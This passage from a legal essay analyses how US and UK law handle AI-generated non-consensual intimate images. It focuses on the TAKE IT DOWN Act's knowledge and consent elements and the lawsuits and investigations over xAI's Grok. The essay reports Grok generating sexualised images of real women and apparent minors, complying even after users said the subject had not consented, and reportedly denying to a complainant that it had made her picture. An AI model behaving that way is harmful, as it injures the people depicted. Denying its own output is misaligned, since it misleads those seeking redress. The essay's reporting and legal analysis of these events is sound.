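- what the picture shows is not a matter of public concern
- he meant the publication to cause harm, or it did cause harm.

The Act does not define "publish". According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a court could give the word its ordinary meaning of making something generally known. Under that reading, emailing a picture to one person would not count. One federal court has read publishing more broadly, under another section of the same statute, to include Twitter direct messages. But if a court finds the word ambiguous, it may resolve the doubt in favour of the accused. The narrow reading would protect a chatbot company whose system shows each picture only to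 the user who asked for it.

Consent must be "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary", and consent to the making of a picture does not establish consent to its publication. So even if the user's typed sentence were true, it would not protect him, because the woman had agreed only to the picture being made.

The condition about voluntary exposure seems intended to exempt lawful adult entertainment, but the phrase "what is depicted" is ambiguous. Miers points out in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* that it could mean the body or the sexual activity rather than the particular image, in which case a woman who had once sold nude pictures of herself would lose the Act's protection. That reading seems wrong at least for forgeries, because a generated picture shows a body that is not hers and that she can't have exposed.

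American courts treat speech as a matter of public concern if it relates to a political or social issue or is of legitimate news interest. Miers worries that prosecutors could exploit this vague test to target satire of politicians, since the Act has no express exception for parody.

The last condition adds another external fact, which is whether publication harms the woman's feelings, finances or reputation. If it does, the prosecution does not have to show that the user intended the harm. When he posts the picture, nobody can know whether it will cause harm.

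### Publishing a picture of a minor

If the person depicted is under 18, consent, public exposure and public concern do not matter. Prosecutors must instead prove that the user meant to "abuse, humiliate, harass, or degrade the minor" or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire. The maximum sentence is three years. The Act excludes images that already count as child pornography or fall under section 1466A, which carry much heavier penalties, so the offence mainly covers nude pictures that show no sexual conduct.

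The required intent partly serves the purpose that consent serves for adults, because it separates the classmate who wants to humiliate a girl from the parent who shares a family photograph. Miers is not convinced that it does this reliably, and gives the example of a relative who posts a bathtub photograph with a mocking caption. But intent is at least a fact about the accused, who knows his own purpose.

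### What "knowingly" covers

The user knew that he was posting a picture, but no court seems to have decided yet whether prosecutors must also prove he knew that the woman had not consented or that she was a minor.

The Act's wording on consent is close to that of the statute in *X-Citement*, where the U.S. Supreme Court applied "knowingly" to a fact that came after an "if". In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), the Court reasoned similarly about a law that forbids anyone to "knowingly" distribute controlled drugs "except as authorized". Prosecutors had to prove that a doctor knew he was prescribing without authority, because authority separated medicine from drug dealing. Consent similarly separates lawful erotica from the crime in the Act. Miers also reads the Act as requiring knowledge that consent was lacking, so that someone who had permission and never heard that the woman had withdrawn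 it would probably not be liable.

Prosecutors have two textual arguments against this reading. For authentic images, the Act requires that the accused "knew or reasonably should have known" that the person expected privacy. The clause on consent to a forgery has no such words, which may suggest that Congress wanted no mental element there. The omission is weak evidence either way, because a legislature that thought "knowingly" already covered the whole list would still have had to write "reasonably should have known" wherever it wanted a lower standard. The second argument is stronger. If "knowingly" covers everything after the "if", it also covers the clause about causing harm, and prosecutors would have to prove that the user knew the harm would follow. Congress can hardly have wanted that, since the clause would then cover little beyond intended harm.

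A court can answer that consent is a circumstance that exists when the user posts the picture, while harm is a later result, and that the presumption of a guilty mind is strongest for circumstances that make conduct criminal. I expect most judges would accept this, or at least require recklessness, because otherwise someone who sincerely and reasonably thought he had permission could go to prison. Under a knowledge standard, though, someone who carelessly published a forgery would not be convicted, even though someone who carelessly published a real photograph might be.

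The Act's wording on age favours the accused more clearly. It forbids anyone to "knowingly publish" a forgery that shows an identifiable person "who is a minor", with no "if" in between. In *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009), a worker had used a false identity number that happened to belong to someone else. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that readers normally apply "knowingly" to the whole object of the verb, so prosecutors had to prove that the worker knew the number was another person's.

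That rule would create the same gap here that troubled Justice Blackburn in *Prince*. The adult offence covers only a person "who is not a minor". Suppose a man posts a forged nude of a girl of 17 to humiliate her, honestly believing that she is 18. He lacks the knowledge for the offence against minors, and she is too young for the adult offence, so he might escape both. Under Brett's rule he would be guilty, because he would have been committing a crime on the facts as he believed them. A man who believed that the girl was 22 and had agreed to publication would not be guilty. But federal courts do not usually vary the mental element from one defendant to another, so a court may have to choose between leaving Blackburn's gap and imposing strict liability for age. The Act's purpose requirement makes strict liability less alarming when the accused meant to humiliate someone, but not when he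 meant only to publish erotica.

### Notice in place of knowledge

Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had a separate duty that avoids these questions. The duty covers websites and apps that serve the public and mainly provide a forum for users' content, and any service that regularly publishes or hosts non-consensual intimate images. Email and broadband providers are exempt. Platforms must let people report images of themselves. A notice needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a brief statement that the sender believes in good faith that the image is not consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.

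The platform's duty depends on whether it has received a valid notice, which it can check in its own records, so it does not have to know whether the woman consented. The notice, like the user's typed sentence, is only an assertion by an interested person, but a platform that believes a false notice removes a lawful picture, whereas a generator that believes a false assurance makes an unlawful one.

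The Federal Trade Commission enforces the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty and treats a failure to "reasonably comply" as an unfair or deceptive practice. The Act does not expressly give victims a right to sue. *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's 48-Hour Deadline* (2025) argues that Section 230 still protects platforms against private claims over a failure to remove users' images.

The Act probably requires platforms to remove generated images, because it defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction. But the Congressional Research Service identified a gap in the drafting that a platform could use to argue otherwise. The criminal provisions mention both "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries", while the removal provisions mention only "intimate visual depictions".

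A notice may also expose a platform to prosecution. Section 230 does not protect platforms from federal criminal law, and Miers argues that a platform notified about a particular image arguably has actual knowledge of it. It could then be unclear whether leaving the image up amounts to "knowingly" publishing it. But a notice proves only that someone has complained, and a platform with good reason to think the complaint false could still deny that it knew.

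### False notices and over-removal

Eric Goldman, in comments added to Miers's essay, writes that a careful platform would have 48 hours to determine whether the sender is the person shown, whether the image is intimate, whether that person consented and whether the First Amendment protects the image. It would have to repeat this for each copy, since a copy might appear in a documentary. Removing everything on request takes much less work. Goldman therefore expects the system to work as a "heckler's veto", with campaigners against pornography sending automated notices about images of strangers.

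Goldman thinks the Act is worse than the copyright law it resembles, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. Under the copyright law, the sender of a notice must declare under penalty of perjury that they have authority to send it, a victim of a knowingly false notice can sue, and an uploader can ask the platform to restore the material. The Act has none of these safeguards. It does protect platforms that remove lawful images in good faith, but Goldman says platforms were rarely liable for removals anyway, so the protection gives them no reason to be careful. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery* notes that the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of this abuse, also fears censorship.

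Goldman himself says, though, that two of the missing safeguards have done little in copyright. He knows of no prosecution for perjury over a notice, and he calls the right to sue over false notices "a complete failure". Restoration has probably been more useful, but it would be risky for intimate images. If an uploader could have a picture restored by disputing the complaint, a frightened woman would have to go to court to keep it offline.

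Supporters of the Act stress the need for speed and national reach. The attorneys general point out that states struggle to force removal by platforms based elsewhere, and that the FTC has wider jurisdiction. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, argued before the Act passed that these images fall within the kinds of speech the Supreme Court already lets Congress regulate. That argument defends the Act's aim better than its removal procedure, because the objection concerns lawful images that platforms remove by mistake. Greeno (2025) praises the Act but proposes changes to meet the free-speech objections.

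The wording "reasonably comply" also gives platforms more discretion than Goldman acknowledges, although he is right that the FTC could investigate a single refusal. A platform cannot check consent, so it makes sense to accept the sender's word on that, but it can see whether a picture is intimate. A politician who reported an unflattering but fully clothed caricature would not have sent a valid request, and a platform could refuse it at little risk. If platforms treat the two questions differently, false notices should mainly lead to the removal of lawful nude pictures. That would still be a real loss to adult performers, whose work strangers can easily target with complaints.

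### Enforcement so far

James Strahler of Ohio was the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act. He pleaded guilty in April 2026 to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. He received 15 years in prison in September, as Cole (2026) reports in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. The forgery offence carries at most two years, so the other crimes must account for most of the sentence.

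In May 2026, prosecutors in New York charged two more men, Cornelius Shannon and Arturo Hernandez, who are presumed innocent. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*, Shannon posted at least 360 albums showing about 90 women, and Hernandez posted about 113 albums showing about 50. In June, the government used the Act to seize two websites that carried hundreds of thousands of forgeries of famous women, according to the department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*.

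None of these cases is likely to settle what "knowingly" covers. A man who posts forgeries of dozens of actresses and politicians can hardly claim he thought they had consented. Beck's *Fake Images and Real Victims* considers the Act useful against such prolific offenders but doubts how well it will work against a former boyfriend or classmate who makes a few images. A mistake about consent is also most plausible for defendants like these.

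The FTC's public steps seem to have been preparatory. In May it sent warning letters to a dozen websites, according to Newsroom America, and it opened a site for complaints about platforms. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (September 2026) tells victims to use that site if a platform misses the 48-hour deadline.

### Britain: a reasonable belief in consent

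English law applies earlier, when someone makes the picture or asks for it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added two offences to the Sexual Offences Act 2003, and both came into force in February 2026. A person commits the first by intentionally creating a "purported intimate image" of an adult who does not consent, without reasonably believing that the adult consents. The second covers requesting such an image, even if nobody makes it. Prosecutors do not have to prove publication or harm. Reasonable excuse is a separate defence.

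The hypothetical user would therefore be at risk of liability as soon as he submitted the request. Prosecutors would have to prove that he had no reasonable belief in the woman's consent, and the court would consider any steps he took to find out. If he never asked her, his typed assurance would show only that he knew consent mattered. This is a negligence standard, much like the English rule on the age of children from 13 to 15.

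The British offences also avoid Blackburn's gap. They cover images that appear to show an adult, while the Protection of Children Act 1978 covers images that appear to show a child. A user who is mistaken about a girl's age cannot escape both laws, because neither depends on her real age.

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires a platform to treat content as illegal if the information reasonably available to it gives reasonable grounds to infer that someone has committed an offence and had the necessary state of mind. A complaint from the woman shown is strong evidence, but the platform must still weigh it instead of simply acting on it. In 2026, Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Act, added measures on intimate images that rely on *hash matching*. Software turns a known image into a digital fingerprint and blocks uploads that match it, so a victim does not have to report every copy. But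 a newly generated picture has no fingerprint on file, so the first upload will get through.

### The picture that nobody publishes

A user who generates the picture and keeps it on his phone commits no offence under the American Act unless he threatens to publish it. For a forgery of an adult, that threat carries up to 18 months in prison. The woman depicted cannot send a notice about a picture she doesn't know exists. In England he has committed a crime, but the police may learn of it only if they search his phone for another reason.

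The developer whose model made the picture has no duty under the American Act in this case. Miers thinks that the removal provisions probably cover generative AI tools but notes that the Act does not explain how they apply to a service that hosts nothing. They seem mostly not to apply to such a service, since a notice must concern an image "published on the covered platform". A deployer that runs a public gallery of its users' pictures would be covered, but one that returns each picture privately probably would not, and a developer that only releases a model's weights has nothing to remove. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty* reports that Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone, but the Act addresses his use of them.

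A deployer whose system posts its pictures publicly, as Grok did on X, is more exposed to liability. Congress applied an older defence to the new offences, protecting companies that only provide access or connection to a network, but that defence does not cover anyone who creates the content. Prosecutors would still have to show that the company published the picture "knowingly", even though no employee had seen it. Minnesota's nudification law removes that obstacle by making the provider liable whether or not anybody publishes the image. Kosseff (2026) writes in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* that the Eighth Circuit's review of the law may settle what state of mind AI companies must have before a state can hold them liable.

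## Grok and the images of real people

On 24 December 2025, xAI let every user of X have Grok alter photographs that other people had posted. Until then, only paying users could do this. The user replied to the post, tagged Grok's account and typed a request, and Grok posted the new picture publicly from its own account. Within days, many people were using Grok to remove the clothes from photographs of women they did not know. By late November 2026, the company faced more than a dozen lawsuits by individuals, according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok AI's Creation of Child Sexual* (2026). Two states and a British member of parliament had also sued. None of the cases seems to have reached a trial, so most of what the claimants say about xAI's conduct is still allegation.

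### The images and the restrictions

AI Forensics, a European non-profit that studies online platforms, collected about 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and about 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January. Fifty-three per cent of the images showed people in minimal clothing, and about four-fifths of those people appeared to be women. About 2 per cent of the images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger.

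The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images from 29 December to 8 January. It estimated that Grok had posted about 3 million sexualised images, of which about 23,000 appeared to depict children. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) reports that nearly 30 per cent of the sexualised images of children that the group identified were still publicly accessible a week or more later. The New York Times estimated more cautiously that at least 1.8 million of 4.4 million images contained sexualised imagery of women.

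These figures measure how many pictures looked sexual, and many of those pictures were probably lawful where the user or the woman lived. For example, a generated picture of an adult in a bikini falls outside the Take It Down Act because it shows no nudity or sexual conduct. Like xAI, the researchers could estimate how old somebody looked, but they could not tell how many of the people had agreed to the pictures.

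xAI first restricted the feature on 8 January, when it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. On 14 January, X announced that it had taken technical measures to stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. xAI also said that it had blocked such images "where it's illegal". Malaysia and Indonesia had by then announced temporary bans on Grok, as OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) reports.

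Elon Musk, who controls the company, wrote on the same day that with adult content switched on, Grok was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults but not of real ones. This rule removes the need to know whether a real woman has consented, but it depends on another external fact, whether she exists. The company can deal with that by assuming that every uploaded photograph shows a real person. Grok would then sometimes refuse to edit a picture of an invented person, but few people would lose much by that.

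In February, Reuters found that Grok still generated sexualised images of people even when users warned it that the subjects had not consented. xAI did not answer Reuters' detailed questions.

### What xAI could not know and what it allegedly knew

When a user asked Grok to undress a stranger, xAI was in much the same position as the deployer that receives the typed sentence "she is 22 and agrees". But X's records did contain some evidence about consent, because the requests often came from an account other than the pictured woman's, and a woman who wants an altered picture of herself can ask for it from her own. This doesn't prove she objected, since friends and couples do make such pictures for each other. It is still better evidence than a typed assurance, because a dishonest user can't change it by typing a different sentence.

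The Reuters tests differ because the user supplied the missing fact, that the woman had not agreed. That statement is more believable than a claim that she had, since inventing a refusal would not improve the user's chances of getting the picture. If the system makes the picture anyway, the company can hardly argue that it had no way to check consent. Its remaining argument would be that only software read the warning, which again raises the question in *Bouck* of whether a company knows what its software processes.

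The claimants mainly allege that xAI knew people would commonly use Grok to make such images, even if it knew nothing about any one woman. Much of their evidence predates the December release. According to the *Class Action Complaint* (2026) that the law firm Berger Montague filed for a South Carolina woman, an xAI employee wrote on X in July 2025 that the company "urgently" needed people for its safety team. In August, xAI launched an image and video generator called Grok Imagine with a "spicy" mode, which another employee said "can do nudity". That month, a reporter who tried it with a celebrity's name received topless videos without asking for nudity.

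Also in August 2025, fifteen groups led by the Consumer Federation of America (2025) called for an investigation of Grok Imagine. They renewed the call in January 2026 in *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (Consumer Federation of America, 2026). They wrote to public authorities, so the first letter shows the danger was public knowledge by August, but not that anybody at xAI had read the letter.

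Later warnings were harder to miss. Thirty-five attorneys general, including Washington's, signed a letter demanding that xAI act. The Oregon Attorney General cites the company's own reports to the CyberTipline, the American clearinghouse for suspected child exploitation. Reports from xAI and X rose from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026. These figures cover all suspected exploitation on the services, including material that Grok did not make, and the rise may partly reflect better detection.

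SpaceX also acknowledged the risk in its filing for a stock-market listing. According to OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), an AI-written summary, SpaceX disclosed that Grok's "spicy" mode had produced nonconsensual explicit images and that the company had set aside over $500 million for possible litigation losses. The filing came several months after the images, so it is poor evidence of what anyone at the company understood in December.

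The date of an image matters because a company's general knowledge of misuse grows over time. For an image made before 24 December, a court would have to decide whether xAI foresaw the misuse or should have foreseen it. By mid-January, when the company announced restrictions, it plainly knew about the misuse. A claimant therefore has a stronger case over an image from February than over one from Christmas Day, even though xAI knew no more about the woman in the later image.

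### Design defect and negligence in California

The South Carolina woman posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on X on 2 January 2026. The next day she found that Grok had publicly posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini. She reported it several times a day, and X removed it on the third day. She says she also complained to Grok and got a reply denying that it had made the picture. She filed a proposed class action in federal court in San José on 23 January, and three other people have since joined her.

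Her main claim is strict liability for a defect in Grok's design. She alleges, among other defects, that xAI had no safeguard to ensure that people appeared in sexualised images only with their consent. On this theory, xAI's not knowing whether she had consented helps her case. She can testify that she never agreed, and she argues that a system is badly designed if it makes such images without being able to find out whether the person consented.

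Strict liability for a design resembles negligence under California's risk-benefit test, which treats a design as defective unless its benefits outweigh its dangers. Two differences help the claimant. The maker's care is no defence, and once the claimant has shown that the design caused her injury, the maker must prove that the benefits were greater. A court can weigh the benefits and dangers without asking what xAI knew about any one woman.

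To show that a safer design was feasible, she says that other image companies filter sexual material out of the training data, hire outsiders to test the system before release, screen requests, instruct the model to refuse, and run software that checks each picture before the user sees it. She also quotes instructions that xAI published for Grok, which told the model that unless otherwise specified it had "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content". A separate safety instruction forbade sexual material involving children but, she alleges, included no equivalent rule for adults who had not consented. If she is right, xAI had addressed one external fact, age, but left the other, consent, to the user.

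The claim faces obstacles. xAI may argue that a chatbot is a service, not a product. In addition, strict product liability developed mainly for physical injuries, whereas she claims distress, harm to her reputation and about five hours of unpaid time off work.

Her negligence claim avoids the argument about products. She must show that xAI owed a duty to the people whose photographs Grok altered, that it "knew or should have known" that they would be harmed, and that a reasonable company would have done more. General knowledge of the risk is enough, because negligence concerns foreseeable kinds of harm. A driver who speeds past a school is negligent even without knowing which child will step into the road.

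She also sues for the commercial use of her likeness, under a California statute that provides damages of at least $750 per person. The statute applies to anyone who "knowingly" uses another person's likeness to advertise or sell something without prior consent, so a court might again have to decide what "knowingly" covers. The more immediate difficulty is showing that xAI used her picture to sell subscriptions, since a user chose the picture.

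Three young women from Tennessee, two of them still minors, filed a separate proposed class action in March. Their lawyers argue in Lieff Cabraser's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) that a generated image is "in a technical sense, the model's own creation". The user types a request, but the model does all the drawing, often on servers that the developer controls. The lawyers also allege that xAI licensed its technology to other companies, often abroad, that sold it to people who used it to make abuse images. In those cases, xAI would be only the developer of the technology.

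The plaintiffs' argument about creation may defeat Section 230 immunity, but it helps less with their claims under federal child pornography law. Victims can sue for damages under these statutes, and the plaintiffs accuse xAI of producing, distributing and possessing illegal images. Their production claim rests on section 2252A(a)(7), which applies to someone who "knowingly" produces altered pictures of identifiable minors with intent to distribute them. It does not rest on section 2251(a), which holds film producers liable even if they do not know a performer's age.

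This choice means the plaintiffs need not show that a girl in an edited photograph "engaged in" sexual conduct. The federal definition of an identifiable minor also covers someone whose childhood photograph was altered after she grew up. But the plaintiffs have to prove knowledge, and if courts follow *X-Citement*, that may include knowledge that the person was a minor. They allege that xAI knowingly produced the images, but much of their supporting detail concerns the kind of image Grok could make.

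The plaintiffs also sue under the federal trafficking law, which makes a person liable for knowingly benefiting from a venture that the person "knew or should have known" was committing trafficking offences. Evidence that misuse was common can help meet this constructive knowledge standard. But the plaintiffs must first persuade a court that generating these images amounts to trafficking, which would require a very broad reading of the statute.

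A Wyoming woman in her twenties joined the suit in July, according to Michigan Public (2026). She alleges that her stepfather used Grok to generate about 7,000 sexually explicit images and that xAI failed to adequately report suspected exploitation. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports that another claimant alleged in August that xAI reuses abusive outputs to train Grok. If that claimant could prove that staff had selected such images for training, xAI could no longer argue that nobody at the company had seen them.

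So far, the courts have mostly ruled on where the cases should proceed. xAI asked the San José judge to move the South Carolina woman's class action to Texas and pause it during related criminal proceedings. It argued that three of the four plaintiffs had accepted X's terms by clicking "Got it" on a notice and continuing to use their accounts. The plaintiffs replied that xAI had produced no picture of the screens they supposedly saw, KQED reported. The judge refused both requests, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*, but that ruling does not decide whether xAI is liable.

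A federal judge in New York reached the opposite result in a similar dispute, refusing in July to delay the transfer of a woman's case to Texas, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026). xAI has also sued Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, arguing that she broke its terms by suing in New York, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. Terms of service can't settle the larger problem, because many people in the pictures never agreed to them. The fourth plaintiff in San José, who alleges that her father used Grok to alter childhood photographs of her, does not appear to use X.

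### Promises about safeguards

On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue, both under consumer protection law. Baltimore had already brought a similar claim under a city ordinance (City of Baltimore, *Complaint*, 2026). *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) compares the states' claims. Virginia alleges that the companies misrepresented their safeguards and how well they enforced them, and intentionally concealed risks. It seeks up to $2,500 for each wilful violation. Oregon also alleges that the companies failed to disclose known defects and that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was "unconscionable". Its maximum is $25,000 for each wilful violation, and it wants the court to count each misleading statement or omission separately.

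For its misrepresentation claims, Virginia needs to prove what the companies told the public and what they knew about their own safeguards, and the evidence for both is in the companies' files. It does not need to prove facts outside the companies, such as whether a particular woman refused consent or a particular girl was 17. These claims are therefore much easier to prove than a claim about one picture.

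However, these claims protect people other than the main victim. The Virginia Attorney General's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX* describes the case as one for "millions of Virginians who maintain accounts on X" whom the company misled. A girl without an account whose classmate altered her school photograph did not rely on anything the company promised. A law against broken promises also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a company that truthfully advertised its chatbot as having no safeguards would not be misleading anyone. Oregon's unconscionability claim partly fills that gap because it challenges the decision to release the product, regardless of what the company said about it.

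Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users to a lagging product, so that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". If the state can prove that, the companies would be in a much worse legal position than if they had carelessly failed to foresee the harm, because they deliberately made it more likely in order to profit.

The company responded the same day with a statement from X's safety team, which did not directly address the lawsuits. The team called protecting children "non-negotiable" and sexual content involving minors, real or generated, "abhorrent". It said that neither this material nor explicit images of real people made without their consent had any place on X or in Grok. It blamed users, saying they had deliberately violated the company's terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". The team said that when some users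 found ways to misuse Grok Imagine earlier in the year, the company "acted promptly" to tighten its protections, which are designed to block any request for explicit images of minors or real people. It added that the company keeps testing and adjusting these protections as abusers change tactics.

The statement added that software screens every request before Grok makes an image and checks every output afterwards. The company said it acts against the account of anyone who tries to break the safeguards and notifies law enforcement. It called attempts to create this material a serious crime, called for those responsible to be prosecuted "to the fullest extent of the law", and promised to keep working with the authorities.

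This is a strong reply to claims about users who defeated real safeguards. It is weaker if Oregon is right that Grok lacked adequate filters and testing when millions of images appeared, and it does not explain the Reuters results, in which users told Grok that the subject had not agreed. xAI's reports to the authorities are also less useful than they sound, since the clearinghouse found more than 90 per cent of them unusable for lack of key information (Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*).

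The statement also weakens the argument that xAI needed to know about consent, because claimants will say that it could have refused in December to generate explicit images of any real person. In federal court, claimants can't use a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier design was defective, but they may use it to show that the improvement was feasible if the company disputes that.

xAI has separately attacked a law that imposes such a refusal. In its challenge to Minnesota's nudification ban, the federal judge who declined to suspend the law found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) considers the law too broad even for readers who dislike both Musk and nudify apps. The company can consistently accept the refusal as its own policy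 while objecting to penalties for each failure.

### A British claim about privacy

Jess Asato, a Labour MP who has publicly criticised Musk and Grok, is suing in the High Court in London. Users had generated sexualised images of her, including a video showing preparations for a sexual assault. She claims misuse of private information and breach of data protection law, and alleges that Grok's design and training made the images possible.

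Claims Journal's *Musk’s SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker’s Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) reports the company's defence, dated 29 October 2026. Its lawyers say that it removed the images that breached its terms, including the video. They argue that reasonable viewers would understand the rest to be AI-generated, "fictitious and implausible", so she had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. One of their data protection arguments is that the company "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". They also say that she is not entitled to the order she wants.

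None of this relies on ignorance of whether Asato had consented. The privacy argument concerns how the pictures look, which the company can see. Under that argument, the less believable a picture is, the safer the company becomes, even though an obvious fake can still humiliate the person shown. Asato, a Labour politician, complains of being sexualised, which can hurt her even if no viewer is deceived.

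The argument about prompts probably concerns who counts as the *controller* of Asato's personal data, which British law defines as whoever determines the purposes and means of processing it. The user chose her as the subject and typed the request, but the company decided how Grok would process her picture. Asato says the company admits rewriting users' requests to add graphic details, taking images from across the internet, and publishing the results from an account it controls. If she is right about the rewriting, the defence is true only of what users typed, not of the instructions that produced the pictures.

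Data protection law also requires a controller to prove that it was not in any way responsible once she shows that an unlawful use of her data caused her harm. Uncertainty about who contributed what to an image therefore counts against the company.

Asato wants the court to order permanent technical measures that prevent Grok from making manipulated images of her. That would solve the consent problem for her, since the company now knows she objects. But to obey, the company would have to recognise her in any photograph a user uploads, so it would have to keep some record of her face. If thousands of people asked for the same protection, it would be running a large facial recognition database of people who wanted nothing to do with the company. Refusing to sexualise any real person would be simpler and would also protect people who didn't know they had to ask.

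### xAI sues its users

In July 2026, xAI filed what seems to be the first lawsuit by an AI company against a user over its own system's output. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reports that xAI sued a South Carolina man in federal court in Texas, alleging that he had used Grok to generate child sexual abuse material in breach of xAI's terms. Police had arrested him earlier that year on charges of sexually exploiting minors. xAI wants unspecified damages and a court order permanently barring him. By November, it had sued at least two people in the United States on similar grounds.

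The claim is for breach of contract, which normally requires no proof of fault. A user who has promised not to make illegal images breaks that promise by making one, whatever he believed about the person's age. xAI therefore holds its users to a stricter standard than it would accept for itself. A reasonable argument for this is that the user picks the photograph and often knows the person. That argument fits the San José plaintiff's allegation about her father, who plainly knew who she was and how old she had been.

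The suits are much less useful for compensating victims, because the damages would go to xAI and a man facing prison is unlikely to have much money. A ruling for xAI would also not decide whether its safeguards were adequate. The user can break his promise to the company while the company is negligent towards the girl in the picture, and tort law often holds two parties responsible for the same injury. Proving the breach may even help xAI's opponents, since xAI has to show that Grok produced an illegal image when the user asked for one.

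### Ofcom's investigation of X

British regulators can also act without proving knowledge of any single image. On 12 January 2026, Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom is examining whether X properly assessed the risk that people in Britain would encounter illegal content, took suitable steps to prevent that, and removed illegal images quickly once it became aware of them. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

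Some of these duties arise before any complaint. A platform that adds a feature for altering strangers' photographs has to consider what people will do with it, so the law expects the company to acquire general knowledge of the risk. Only the duty to remove a picture depends on learning about that picture. Failing to assess the risk is itself a breach, so the Act does not reward a company for choosing not to look.

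Ofcom's investigation covers X, but Ofcom said in February 2026 that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, because the Act covers only some kinds of chatbot. A picture that Grok posted on X and an identical one it sent privately to a user could therefore fall under different rules, although the woman's consent was unknown in both cases.

### Should general knowledge be enough?

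American courts have usually refused to treat general knowledge as knowledge of a particular wrong when the defendant only provided a service. In *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), the jeweller showed that many items sold as Tiffany silver on eBay were counterfeit, and eBay knew that counterfeits were a problem. The federal appeals court in New York held that eBay was liable only if it knew which particular listings were fake or deliberately avoided finding out. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, which knew that the Islamic State group used their services. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that this did not amount to aiding the attack.

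Both decisions rest partly on how little the company had to do with the wrong. eBay did not make the jewellery, and the social networks had treated Islamic State much like any other user. The decisions therefore protect X as a host better than they protect xAI, whose system made the picture and, on X, also published it.

A more basic reason for caution is that any company with enough customers knows some of them will do harm. A car maker can predict fairly accurately how many people its cars will kill next year, but nobody thinks it knowingly kills them. If knowing that some misuse is statistically certain counted as knowing about each case, every large company would meet the knowledge standard for every kind of misuse. The rule would in effect make companies strictly liable for being large, while a small firm with the same rate of misuse might escape liability.

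The rate of misuse matters more than the total. Suppose a deployer knows that nineteen in twenty requests to undress somebody in another user's post lack that person's consent. It then knows there is a high probability that the next request lacks consent too. That seems to meet the *Model Penal Code*'s test for knowledge, since the deployer has no basis for believing that the person agreed. Knowing how often consent is missing can therefore come very close to knowing that it is missing in a particular case.

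Age and consent are both external facts, but they call for different evidence because software can check a picture for apparent age and can't check it for consent. If the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimates are roughly right, about one sexualised image in 130 appeared to depict a child, but xAI can infer very little from that rate about whether the next picture will. A claimant should look at how often such requests are abusive when the issue is consent, and at what the company's checks found or would have found when the issue is age.

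Statistics seem a legitimate way to show what a deployer was aware of when its system made the picture, even though courts distrust bare statistics. If 900 of 1,000 people in a stadium sneaked in without paying, most lawyers would refuse to hold a randomly chosen spectator liable for the ticket, because the statistics would be the only proof that this spectator did something wrong. In a suit against a deployer, the woman can testify that she did not agree, so the statistics are needed only to show the company's awareness.

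Even so, a high rate seems a poor basis for convicting a company of a crime that requires knowledge of a minor's age, given the stigma and penalties. Recklessness describes the conduct better, and it lets a court consider the reasons for the activity. A car maker accepts some deaths because cars are useful and it has taken precautions, but it is hard to name a comparable benefit from letting people digitally undress strangers in photographs.

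For civil damages, general knowledge should usually be enough. The claimants criticise xAI's decision to release the feature and keep it running, and the facts relevant to that decision were general. No employee chose to make a picture of the South Carolina woman, so whether the company knew that she objected is relevant to a choice that nobody at xAI made.

The rule would need one safeguard, to keep it from discouraging companies from looking for abuse. Oregon uses the company's reports of suspected exploitation as evidence that it knew of the problem. Federal law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material they know about, but not to search for it. If each report strengthens the case against the company that files it, the easiest defence is to stop searching. A court can reduce that incentive by asking what the company did after its reports. Where abuse on a service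 was predictable, the court can also treat a failure to look as at least as serious as finding the images and responding badly.

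## Chatbots and the age of the user

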